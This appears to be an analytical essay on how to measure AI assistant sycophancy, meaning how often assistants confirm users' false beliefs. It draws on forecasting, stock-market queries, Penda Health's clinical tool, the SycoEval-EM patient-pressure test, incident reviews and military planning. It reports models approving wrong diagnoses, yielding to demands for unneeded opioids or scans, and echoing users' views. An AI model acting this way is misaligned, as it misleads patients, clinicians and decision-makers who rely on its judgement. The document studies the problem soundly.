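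How much weight a user's forecast deserves also depends on how well the assistant forecasts without it. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts came from a single round in 2024. Whoever is right, those systems can use tools and several models at once, whereas the baseline models that scored 51.5 were hardly better than a coin toss. A user who has read the morning's news may deserve a lot of weight if the assistant forecasts like those baseline models, but the same deference from one of the best systems would more often be sycophancy.

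### Outcomes that move together

The margins so far assume independent events, but users often make forecasts that depend on the same news. If twenty people each predict that a different bank's shares will rise, one bad day for banks can prove most of them wrong. For groups of equal size,

effective number = number of forecasts / [1 + (group size − 1) × correlation]

If 1,000 forecasts come in groups of 20 and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the forecasts carry as much information as about 95 independent ones (1,000 / 10.5). If the 1,000 forecasts had the same probabilities as the invented set, the margin of error on the earned weight would be ±0.40 instead of ±0.12.

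Adding more users doesn't help much if they are all talking about the same events. Ten times as many forecasts on the same 50 groups of events would raise the effective number only from 95 to about 100, while ten times as many groups would raise it to about 950.

Correlation also weakens the case against the user who said 80%. If the 100 invented events had come in five groups of 20 with the same correlation, 55 successes would be just under two standard deviations below the expected 80, which could be bad luck.

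A log that covers a single season can mislead in either direction. If share prices rose throughout, optimistic users' forecasts will seem to deserve a large weight, and an assistant that agreed with them will seem to have judged well. When researchers resample whole events to get a margin of error, they should group questions that depend on the same event, even if the wording differs. For example, "Will the bank cut rates?" and "Will mortgages get cheaper?" can depend on the same announcement. Resampling also can't make up for a log that contains no period of falling prices.

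### Forecasters and investors who used assistants

A search found no study that links the forecasts users state in chats with both the assistant's replies and the later outcomes. Several studies include some of these data.

Schoenegger and colleagues compared people's forecasts with the actual outcomes. Their 991 participants could send an assistant up to 25 messages while making six forecasts. One group used GPT-4 Turbo instructed to forecast carefully, and another used the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Errors were 24% to 28% lower with GPT-4 Turbo than in the control group, with no significant difference between the two versions.

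This happened even though the overconfident version's own forecasts were worse on all six questions. When asked directly how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December, it gave a figure 471% too high, while the careful version's figure was 20% too high. Much of the similarity in people's results came from the Bitcoin question, which some participants may have confused with Bitcoin's price. Without it, errors were 41% lower with the careful version and 29% lower with the overconfident one. So the accuracy of people's final forecasts is a poor guide to the quality of what the assistant told them. The study didn't record what people believed before the chat, and the results don't cover whether the assistant moved towards numbers that participants suggested.

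Conlon and Schwardmann recorded people's leanings first, then kept about 10,000 of their chats. One task was to forecast what $100 invested in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, would be worth in three years. Roughly 500 people made that forecast, which will resolve in March 2029. They will all share one outcome, so even with a perfect link to the result, we would learn very little about how much weight their views deserved. Another task, forecasting a company's earnings, had a correct answer, but the company was hypothetical.

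*How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to real use. It draws on 1.7 million stock-related queries from the first half of 2024 on one of China's largest AI platforms, and compares the tone of the answers with share prices. When an answer was positive, the share tended to do better than expected that day, according to HEC Paris' *Interpreting the Stock Market Depends on How Well You Interact*. The link was stronger when users reacted well to the answer, for example with a thumbs-up.

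That doesn't show that the assistant predicted anything. The price may have risen in the morning, and the assistant may have described the rise in the afternoon. In CUHK Business School's *How retail investors use GenAI to navigate stock markets*, co-author Wu Fan says the AI echoes existing market sentiment, and users who trust its answers may push the price up by acting on them. Queries also rose around company announcements, so many conversations probably depended on the same news.

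The study scored the tone of answers, not the accuracy of users' forecasts. To count false confirmations in the same data, researchers would need to find queries in which the user predicted that a share price would rise or fall by a certain date. Checking those predictions would be easier than finding them, because share prices are public.

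## When follow-up shows a diagnosis was wrong

Evidence of whether a diagnosis was right is usually recorded only in that patient's file. Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, and its records include both an AI tool's response to each diagnosis and some of what happened to the patient. Most of the clinicians who use the tool are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised practice.

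### A green tick on a diagnosis

The tool, AI Consult, runs inside Penda's electronic medical record. When a clinician fills in a field and moves on to the next, the software sends the notes, without identifying details, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) explains the colours. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up that the clinician must view before continuing.

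A clinician who records a diagnosis states a belief, and the model confirms it by returning green. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) prints the model's instructions in full. Under them, green is only for diagnoses that accurately reflect the notes, and it means the clinician "may safely proceed". In one of the paper's examples, a 16-year-old had a fever, a sore throat and a positive strep test, and the clinician recorded strep throat. The model returned green, explained that the diagnosis fitted the findings and recommended antibiotics. Clinicians also seem to read the tool's approval as confirmation. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes some of its feedback as "you're on the right track".

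A green rating on a wrong diagnosis is a false confirmation. To separate sycophancy from an error the model would have made on its own, researchers could rerun the case with the diagnosis field blank and ask the model for the most likely diagnosis. Neither of the two main Penda studies reports such a test.

### What the 2025 study found

Early in 2025, Penda randomly gave about half its clinicians access to AI Consult. Korom and colleagues, some of whom work for Penda or OpenAI, compared visits with and without the tool. They report 39,849 visits in total, but their group counts add up to 39,579. OpenAI paid for the study. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

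In the main period, from March to mid-April, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%), a difference of about one visit in 18. This is the tool's overall effect, so it combines errors that red and yellow alerts prevented with any that a green tick left in place.

For each type of decision, Korom and colleagues also compared the physicians' ratings with the colour of the tool's final output. Among diagnoses the tool finally marked green, the physicians found a clinically meaningful error in 20.5%. This figure is close to the share of confirmations that were false, measured in real clinics.

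A false-confirmation rate also needs the number of visits in each colour, which the paper doesn't give alongside the error rates. The widths of the confidence intervals imply approximate numbers, however, because a larger group has a narrower interval:

| Final colour for the diagnosis | Share with an error | Visits (estimated) | With an error | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 20.5% | 1,240 | 250 | 990 |
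| Yellow | 35.3% | 1,400 | 490 | 910 |
| Red | 46.2% | 320 | 150 | 170 |
| Total | 30% | 2,960 | 890 | 2,070 |

On these estimates, the tool gave green to about 250 of 890 faulty diagnoses, a false-confirmation rate of roughly 28%, and to only about 48% of the sound ones. Its d′, which measures how well a checker distinguishes true from false, is therefore about 0.5, compared with 1.53 for the assistant in the invented example of 10,000 conversations.

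The false-confirmation rate depends heavily on whether yellow counts as a confirmation. Under the instructions, yellow is for diagnoses that broadly fit the notes but need more evidence, such as possible appendicitis without a scan. That is closer to an objection than to a confirmation. But a clinician who never opens the bell sees no objection, and if yellow counted as a confirmation, the rate would be about 83%.

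### How good the verdicts were

The 28% is only as reliable as the physicians' ratings. Two physicians independently rated about a quarter of the visits. Their agreement beyond chance on whether the diagnosis contained an error (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.232, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If physicians find errors in 30% of diagnoses, this kappa means that when one finds an error, a second agrees only about 46% of the time. Such random disagreement makes green and red diagnoses look more alike than they are, so the tool may distinguish them better than a d′ of 0.5 suggests.

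An error also didn't always mean that the stated belief was false, because the physicians could mark a diagnosis down when an important second one was missing. In one case, a clinician may have been right to record tonsillitis in a two-year-old, but the child's blood test also showed anaemia. The physicians separately judged the main diagnosis to be probably wrong in 26.5% of visits without the tool and 23.2% with it, but the paper doesn't break these figures down by colour.

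The biggest gap is that the ratings used no information from after the visit. The physicians read the same notes as the tool. If a clinician forgot to ask about a swollen leg, the physicians and the tool could both accept a diagnosis of a pulled muscle, and only a later scan would show the mistake.

Korom and colleagues suggest that language models could rate far more visits, once they have been checked against physicians on a sample. The two OpenAI models they tried agreed with physicians more than physicians agreed with each other. Using such models to count false confirmations would be risky, because a model from the same developer as the tool may accept the same wrong diagnoses, which are the cases that need to be counted.

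Penda's staff telephone patients eight days after a visit. Of the patients whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% said they were no better, compared with 4.3% of those whose clinicians didn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and only about 38% of patients answered. Feeling better is also weak evidence that the care was right. Patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere when the physicians judged their medicines inappropriate (7.9%) than when they judged them appropriate (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think patients were reacting to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. Such an outcome can reward giving people what they want, as a thumbs-up click can.

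### What the silent runs could add

In the comparison group, AI Consult stored a colour for each decision but showed the clinician nothing, which Penda calls shadow mode. The error rates by colour combine these visits with those in which clinicians saw the output, although the rates for the two groups measure different things.

A clinician who sees a red alert may change the diagnosis until the tool returns green, and the final green then endorses a diagnosis that the tool helped to create. In the silent group, the diagnosis is the clinician's own, so the colours there better measure how often the tool would endorse a clinician's mistake.

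Comparing the groups could also show whether false confirmations do harm. Among visits where the tool's first output on the diagnosis was green, a researcher could compare later errors and outcomes between clinicians who saw the tick and those who didn't. If a tick discourages clinicians from reconsidering, those who saw it should correct fewer wrong diagnoses. The groups wouldn't match perfectly, because clinicians with the tool learned to avoid alerts, and the share of their visits that started with a red output fell from 45% to 35%. The paper reports that diagnostic errors fell by 31.5% in visits with at least one red alert, but it gives no separate result for visits that began green.

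Penda's reviews of possible harm wouldn't settle this either. Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study. The tool's advice didn't create a new risk in any of them, but in three, including a child's misdiagnosed peptic ulcer, it failed to suggest a safer alternative. The paper doesn't give the colour for those three. If any was green, it was a false confirmation, which the reviews would leave out by counting only new risks as harm.

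Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, looked for harmful advice from an earlier version of the tool, which gave feedback only when clinicians asked for it. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115, of which 67 ended up in the final notes. The harm came mostly from what the tool added, whereas a false confirmation leaves a clinician's existing mistake uncorrected.

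### The 2026 randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with a larger follow-up effort, which ran at Penda's 16 clinics from April to July 2025. It covered 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, 52 with the tool and 51 without. Researchers telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit and kept trying those who didn't answer, so they lost fewer than 1% to follow-up. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool then decided whether each reported problem was a treatment failure.

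Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it, but the 95% interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, one of which contributed 1,088 patients to the first group and 401 to the second. NPR reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which describes the adjusted odds and not the raw counts. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

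An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. These results are useful evidence about the tool's objections, but they can't show how many wrong diagnoses it approved. A tool that approved almost every diagnosis could still get a perfect score if its few alerts were well founded.

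The researchers switched the tool off in the control group, so the trial has no silent outputs for comparison. The physicians judging treatment failure didn't see the tool's outputs, which protected them from bias. The paper doesn't link the colours to the failures afterwards.

The join would be simple. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the 4,693 visits ended with green on the diagnosis and that 2% of those failed, or about 56 failures among 2,816 visits, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.5% to 2.5%. The remaining 46 failures would fall among 1,877 yellow and red visits, a rate of 2.5%. The margin of error on the difference between the two rates would be almost twice the difference, even before accounting for the fact that patients of the same clinician aren't independent.

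Researchers would learn more from reading the 56 files than from comparing the rates. The panel could check whether the diagnosis recorded in each file was wrong, and each wrong one would be a confirmed false confirmation. Experts in the trial also rated the notes from 2,000 visits, including whether the diagnosis was appropriate. If half of those visits had the tool and 200 of the diagnoses in that half were wrong, the share of wrong diagnoses that had received green would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

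Other researchers may soon be able to try this. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the notes, the tool's outputs with their colours, the clinical outcomes and the 2,000 expert ratings within a year of publication, and will consider requests for earlier access.

### Treatment failure is not a wrong diagnosis

In the trial, treatment failure meant that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, had an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety event. Safety events included missed diagnoses, inappropriate prescriptions, late referrals and deaths. A patient can get worse after a correct diagnosis, as can happen with pneumonia, or recover after a wrong one, as usually happens when a clinician mistakes a viral sore throat for a bacterial one.

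The second problem is much more common. Physicians in the 2025 study found errors in about 30% of diagnoses, but only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. If the error rate was similar in both, more than nine in ten faulty diagnoses led to no recorded failure.

Treating every failed treatment as proof of a wrong diagnosis can also badly distort the false-confirmation rate. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 beliefs in the invented example are diagnoses, of which 300 are wrong, and the assistant confirms 40% of the wrong ones and 90% of the right ones. Treatment fails for 30 people with a wrong diagnosis and 20 with a right one. At those rates, the assistant confirmed 12 of the wrong diagnoses and 18 of the right ones. A researcher who counts all 50 diagnoses as wrong will calculate a false-confirmation rate of 60% instead of 40%, because the 18 correct confirmations are counted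 as false.

Research on diagnostic error often uses yet another standard. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, which reviewed records from 21 English general practices, counts an error only where there is evidence that someone could have made a correct or earlier diagnosis. This is fairer to doctors, who can't detect a disease before it shows, but it finds fewer cases than a count of false verdicts would. The missed opportunities are more useful for judging the assistant, since it could have helped with those.

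### Working from symptoms and diseases

Hospitals have long had the same problem, because nobody labels a wrong diagnosis when it is made. Many search their records for warning signs such as unexpected return visits, according to *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*. Return visits in general are a poor guide to error, but *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department* reports better results from pairing a specific symptom with a specific disease, such as dizziness with stroke.

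Johns Hopkins Medicine's *A Method to Measure Diagnostic Errors from Big Data* presents Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE) as a general method for hospitals to monitor their mistakes. A researcher can start with patients who had a stroke and check whether a hospital had recently sent them home with a harmless diagnosis, or start with patients sent home with a harmless diagnosis and count the strokes that follow. Either way, the researcher has to compare the count with the number expected by chance, since someone with an ear infection can also have an unrelated stroke.

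The same method would suit an assistant's logs. In a hypothetical set, separate from the 10,000 conversations, 20,000 users say their sore calf is a pulled muscle. The assistant agrees with 15,000 of them and tells the other 5,000 to get checked. Within 30 days, hospitals find blood clots in 100 of the 20,000 users, including 40 whom the assistant had agreed with. If one person in a thousand has a clot each year, chance would account for only about two of the 100.

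Looking back from the 100 clots gives a false-confirmation rate of 40% for this pair, while looking forward from the 15,000 confirmations shows that 0.27% of them missed a clot. The second figure alone could reassure a developer. Looking back also needs far less data, because a researcher has to find the conversations of only 100 patients instead of the hospital records of 20,000 users. Whether either method is allowed will depend on the rules for health records.

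Neither direction finds every false belief. A user whose calf pain came from an infected wound was also wrong to blame a muscle, but a search for clots won't include that case. A study would need to choose its list of pairs in advance, and would probably begin with the diseases that do the most harm when missed.

The length of the follow-up matters more than it does in hospital studies, because the assistant's reply affects how soon the correct diagnosis is made. Users told to get checked might have a scan the next day, while those told to stretch might wait until the leg swelled. If a three-day window caught 50 of the 60 clots in the first group and 10 of the 40 in the second, the false-confirmation rate would appear to be 17% instead of 40%. Some people in the second group may never have a scan, which is a form of verification bias.

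SPADE measures errors on average, and *Automating detection of diagnostic error of infectious diseases using machine learning* notes that SPADE's results are hard to interpret for a single patient. Billing records show that a clot followed a visit for calf pain, but not whether anyone could have suspected it. A conversation also shows whether the user mentioned swelling or a recent long flight. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* proposes combining the two kinds of evidence. A language model would first extract diagnoses from the notes, SPADE would remove cases in which the later disease couldn't plausibly explain the earlier symptoms, and other AI tools would screen the rest. A log study could do the same and have physicians review the cases that remain.

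### Patients who insist

AI Consult reads notes, and no one argues with it. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when a patient argues. Each of 19 models, all available in October 2025, played an emergency doctor while another model played the patient. The patient demanded a CT scan for a migraine, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection, or opioids for a strained back, all of which clinical guidelines advise against. The doctor model had the relevant guideline in its instructions. The patient pressed the demand for ten exchanges, using one of five tactics, such as expressing fear of a brain tumour or citing a supposed medical study.

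Across 1,425 simulated conversations, the rate at which each model gave in ranged from 0% to 100%. Two models never gave in, and six did more than half the time. Models agreed to 44% of requests for scans, 38% for antibiotics and 27% for opioids. Rates varied little by tactic, from 35% to 39%. Models that were newer, larger or had high scores on medical knowledge tests didn't consistently give in less often.

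A model's tendency to resist or give in would probably carry over in part to cases where a patient insists on a diagnosis, but the test doesn't measure that directly. A model can order the scan, as the patient asked, while saying that a tumour is very unlikely. It can also agree that the infection sounds bacterial but refuse to prescribe antibiotics.

Peng and colleagues had three language models judge each conversation and checked the results against two physicians on 95 of them. Agreement on whether the doctor model had given in was almost perfect, with a kappa of 0.957. Among the physicians rating diagnoses at Penda, kappa was only 0.232. The tasks differed, and so did the formulas slightly, but the figures suggest that a log study of diagnoses should devote more of its physicians' time to judging whether the diagnoses were correct than to labelling the replies.

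The test also has no patients who need the care they ask for, so a model could get a perfect score even if it would refuse a scan to someone with a sudden, severe headache and a weak arm. Adding matching patients who do need it would show which of the two models that never gave in can tell the two kinds of patient apart.

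## When a review after the event finds the belief false

The engineer who blamed an outage on the latest software release learned from a review two weeks later that an expired certificate had caused it. Many organisations hold such reviews, so they are a promising way to check beliefs about work. But people hold them to do better next time, not to settle whether a colleague's belief was true, and the reviewers nearly always know the outcome.

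### The after-action review

The best-known kind of review comes from the US Army. Until the 1970s, umpires decided who had won a training exercise, partly by judging how fast and noisy an attack was. The senior umpire then lectured the soldiers on their mistakes. *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999) reports that these critiques often lacked credibility and caused resentment.

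In the mid-1970s, Army researchers introduced the after-action review. They modelled it partly on the group interviews that the historian S. L. A. Marshall had held with soldiers straight after combat in the Second World War. New equipment also meant the discussion could start from a record instead of an umpire's opinion. In a system from 1973, each soldier had a numbered helmet and a telescope on his rifle. To claim a hit, he had to fire a blank and report his opponent's number.

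The U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013) has participants begin with what was supposed to happen, then ask what happened, why it happened and how the unit can improve. Everyone in a squad or platoon takes part, while larger units may send only commanders and other key people. A trainer who watched the exercise typically leads the discussion and lets the unit draw the conclusions. Observers bring notes in time order, with the names and places involved. The U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025) describes a newer manual that also covers reviews in combat and stresses recording the lessons.

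Such notes mainly record what people did. An observer can note what a platoon leader believed about the enemy at 10:40 only if the leader said it aloud.

Aviation has better evidence in serious cases, because official investigators can often use a cockpit voice recording, which captures some of what the crew believed before they knew how the flight would end. Pilots who file incident reports already know the outcome when they write them. Software teams write postmortems, reports that usually include a timeline and a root cause. As in the Army, the people involved often write the report themselves, but they can draw on system logs and chat messages with exact times.

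### What a review has to record

To serve as a verdict on a stated belief, a review needs four things. The details below are invented to fit the outage example.

| What to record | Outage example (invented details) |
|---|---|
| The belief, in the user's words, with the time | "It's the new release", 14:09 |
| The evidence available then | The release went out at 14:01 and errors began at 14:05; nobody had checked the certificate |
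| What the assistant said | It agreed and wrote the commands for a rollback |
| What people established later, and how | The certificate expired at 14:05; the rollback changed nothing, and a new certificate ended the outage |

The belief should come from the conversation log, because people misremember what they used to think. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that hadn't.

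The assistant may have had different evidence from the user. In *AI incidents are decision failures. Your postmortem should reflect that*, the software company Cribl observes that teams often spend hours debating whether a model was wrong before asking whether it had the information it needed. If the assistant could have read the certificate's expiry date and the engineer couldn't, the assistant's agreement was a worse mistake than the engineer's guess.

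The root cause named in a review may be only the reviewers' best guess, and many failures have several causes. If the new release had made the system depend on the old certificate, "the release is to blame" would be partly true, so the study should record the belief as unresolved.

### Contradicted later or unreasonable at the time

When reviewers say that a belief "turned out false", they may mean that later facts contradicted it, or that it was unreasonable given the facts available at the time. The engineer blamed a release for errors that began four minutes after it. Later facts contradicted this belief, but the timing of the errors had made it reasonable.

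Suppose that in another outage, a colleague blames the database without investigating, because it was at fault last time. It happens to be at fault again, so the belief is true even though the colleague's judgement was poor. An assistant that agreed would get credit for confirming a true belief, although it should have suggested checking.

Reviewers often judge the decision instead of the belief behind it. If a rollback takes two minutes and does no harm, it can be worth trying even when the release is probably not at fault, so a reviewer's approval of the rollback doesn't show whether the release was the cause. Pfaff (2026) makes a similar point about military planning in *From Reliability to Fit*, noting that a plan can fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed even if it rested on spurious correlations.

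The difference can change which replies look like failures. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 beliefs in the invented example are about the cause of a problem at work, and reviewers have judged each one both ways.

| Invented example | Reasonable at the time | Unreasonable at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Later found true | 600 (assistant confirmed 580) | 100 (assistant confirmed 50) |
| Later found false | 180 (assistant confirmed 90) | 120 (assistant confirmed 30) |

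The false-confirmation rate is 40% (120 out of 300), as in the full example. But in 90 of those 120 cases, a careful colleague might also have endorsed the belief. The assistant confirmed 80 unreasonable beliefs in all, and 50 of them don't count as false confirmations because they happened to be true. Those 80 confirmations are a better guide than the 120 to how often the assistant should have known better, though only a neutral replay could show whether it was deferring to the user.

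### Experiments on judging after the fact

A reviewer deciding whether a belief was reasonable has to ignore what happened next. Fischhoff's experiments suggest that this is hard. Students in Israel read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Each of four other groups also read a sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened.

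Among English-speaking students, those who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that Britain had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the events, and reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability every time, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

Asking people to disregard the outcome barely helped. In a second experiment, 80 students tried to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the result, and the average difference was still 9.2 points. The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. For example, the students read that British officers had learned caution only after heavy setbacks. Those told that Britain had won rated the relevance of this detail at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those told that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

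Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two failures and one success, which had 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Some people can also correct for hindsight. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who had first judged with hindsight gave the actual outcome an average probability of 58.85%, then lowered it to 49.22% when asked to judge as if they didn't know the outcome. Still, a study shouldn't depend on its reviewers making this correction.

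Fischhoff's hindsight bias concerns how likely an outcome seems in retrospect. People can also rate a decision lower because it ended badly, even when they know exactly how likely that was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70.

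Simple gambles gave the same result. In one, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

Baron and Hershey asked eight people in the first experiment whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, yet all four had rated successful decisions higher. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023) repeated that experiment with 692 people and showed the good and bad endings to different participants. Success raised ratings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even among people who said outcomes shouldn't count, the difference was 0.64 standard deviations.

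These biases matter more for judging whether the engineer should have suspected the certificate than for judging whether it had expired. Suppose reviewers call a belief reasonable if the evidence made it at least 50% likely, and the evidence available at 14:09 made the release 55% likely to be the cause. A reviewer who knows about the certificate, and whose estimate shifts by Fischhoff's average, would put the release at about 44% and call the belief unreasonable. Training an assistant on many such reviews would teach it to object to sound judgements.

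### Safeguards for reviewers

The most direct remedy is to have a reviewer judge the belief before learning the result. The reviewer reads the user's statement and the evidence available when the user made it, estimates how likely the belief was to be true, decides whether it was reasonable, and only then opens the rest of the file. Software should export the evidence, because a person who knows the cause may leave out facts that now seem irrelevant. The assistant's reply should also stay hidden until the reviewer has finished, since a persuasive reply could sway the reviewer as it may have swayed the user.

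An after-action review can't easily work this way, because its participants were there and know the result, and some may have a reputation to protect. The team can still hold its usual discussion while someone from another team, who hasn't heard what happened, judges the belief separately.

A second reviewer, working alone, reduces the effect of random mistakes. If each reviewer misjudges one reasonable belief in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will misjudge the same belief only 4% of the time. But if both know the result, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and their agreement will make their judgments look more accurate than they are.

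Reviewers also need to examine some successes. Failures trigger most reviews, and Baron and Hershey note that a commission of inquiry rarely follows a policy that turned out well. The Army's guide calls for a review after every training event, whatever the result. In the invented example, 50 of the 700 confirmed beliefs that were true were unreasonable. A random sample of 70 of the 700 would contain about five unreasonable beliefs, which gives an estimate of 50 with a margin of error of about 40. Reviewing 350 would cut the margin to about 13.

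### Reviews that include the assistant's transcript

Some software teams already keep the assistant's work in the incident record. Datadog, a monitoring software company, stores the full investigation by its AI agent, Bits, there so that teams can read it during a postmortem.

The review provides much of what a verdict needs, but it risks circular reasoning because the agent's summary includes the agent's own findings on the root cause. Suppose an engineer blames a certificate for an outage and the agent goes along with that theory. If the reviewers copy the cause from the agent's summary, they will conclude that the engineer was right. Someone should therefore confirm the cause from other evidence, such as whether the outage ended when the team replaced the certificate.

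tianpan.co's *AI-Assisted Incident Response* (2026), a blog post for engineers, says that almost no teams track when responders override the AI's diagnosis. Cases in which the AI accepted a responder's wrong diagnosis would be harder to find, since there was no disagreement to record. A search found no organisation in any field that has published how often its assistant confirmed beliefs that a review later found false.

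A British police inspection shows why reviewers need the transcript. Before a football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025, West Midlands Police recommended giving the away fans no tickets. The home secretary asked the police inspectorate to examine the force's assessment, and the chief inspector replied in a letter of 14 January, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* (Jacques, 2026) reports the chief inspector's conclusion that confirmation bias had influenced the recommendation. It also reports that false intelligence from AI had helped to justify the ban.

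An assistant may have told an officer what the officer already believed, or it may have invented something in reply to a neutral question. The officer's exact words would help show which happened. The inspectors also couldn't learn from any later event whether admitting the fans would have led to disorder, so they could judge only whether the evidence had supported that fear.

### Sycophantic military assistants

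Armed forces are adopting AI assistants for planning and targeting. In *Digital Yes-Men*, Kwik (2025) argues that a sycophantic assistant would worsen its users' existing biases in the short term and lead the organisation to trust it too much in the long term. The Asser Institute, where Kwik works, summarises the paper in *Digital yes-men* (2025) with the example of an assistant that tells an officer a target is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing. Kwik recommends training models to challenge wrong assumptions and teaching officers to avoid wording that invites agreement, because better design alone can't remove the problem.

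If the officer had first said that the building was empty, the reply would be a false confirmation, and a review after the strike might show this. But the example is hypothetical, and Kwik presents both harms as theoretical.

In *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement*, Srivatsan (2026) goes further and blames sycophancy for failures in the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Srivatsan, a retired Indian naval commander, says planning tools favoured the contained escalation their commanders expected. The tools generated other scenarios, but these carried a "low confidence" label and ended up in annexes. Iran then attacked Gulf energy supplies and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz.

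Srivatsan offers no transcripts or rates to support this. The article also says the tools had learned from Iran's past behaviour, which could have produced the same low estimates for a commander with no opinion. The closure also does not prove that a low estimate was unreasonable, and anyone judging that now already knows the outcome, as most of Fischhoff's students did. The military concern so far rests on reasoning, not on measured rates from military use.

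Measuring sycophancy in military advice would be difficult, because some judgements are never clearly shown to be right or wrong. Pfaff notes that people may still dispute an assessment of enemy intent after the event. Vague advice is also hard to check. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) retells the story of King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack the Persians and was told that he would destroy a great empire if he did. He attacked and destroyed his own empire, so no review could have found the oracle's answer false.

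Srivatsan proposes requiring commanders to name, before an operation, observable conditions that would show the plan's core assumptions are wrong. This would let reviewers later check those conditions against events and use the conversation log to see whether the assistant had questioned the assumptions or simply built on them.

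## Verdicts that have not arrived yet

The ultrasound that found the blood clot came after eight days, and the outage review came after two weeks. The S&P 500 forecasts that Conlon and Schwardmann collected won't resolve until 2029. Anyone who analyses a log before all the verdicts are in has to decide how to treat the beliefs that don't have one yet. Delay causes errors even if every verdict eventually arrives. Beliefs that never get a verdict are a separate problem.

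Statisticians call a case censored when they know only that the event hadn't happened by the time they looked. A confirmed belief without a verdict is censored. Its truth is still unknown, so a researcher who counts it as true because nobody has complained is making an assumption.

### The invented example after 30 days

In the invented example of 10,000 conversations, the assistant confirmed 7,500 beliefs. Suppose that after 30 days, verdicts have arrived for half of the true ones and a fifth of the false ones.

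| Confirmed beliefs (invented) | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict in by day 30 | 3,150 | 240 | 3,390 |
| Still waiting | 3,150 | 960 | 4,110 |
| Total | 6,300 | 1,200 | 7,500 |

The researcher doesn't yet know how many of the 4,110 beliefs without a verdict are false. Among beliefs with a verdict, 7.1% of confirmations (240 of 3,390) were of false beliefs, less than half the final figure of 16%. Counting the beliefs without a verdict as true would lower the share to 3.2%.

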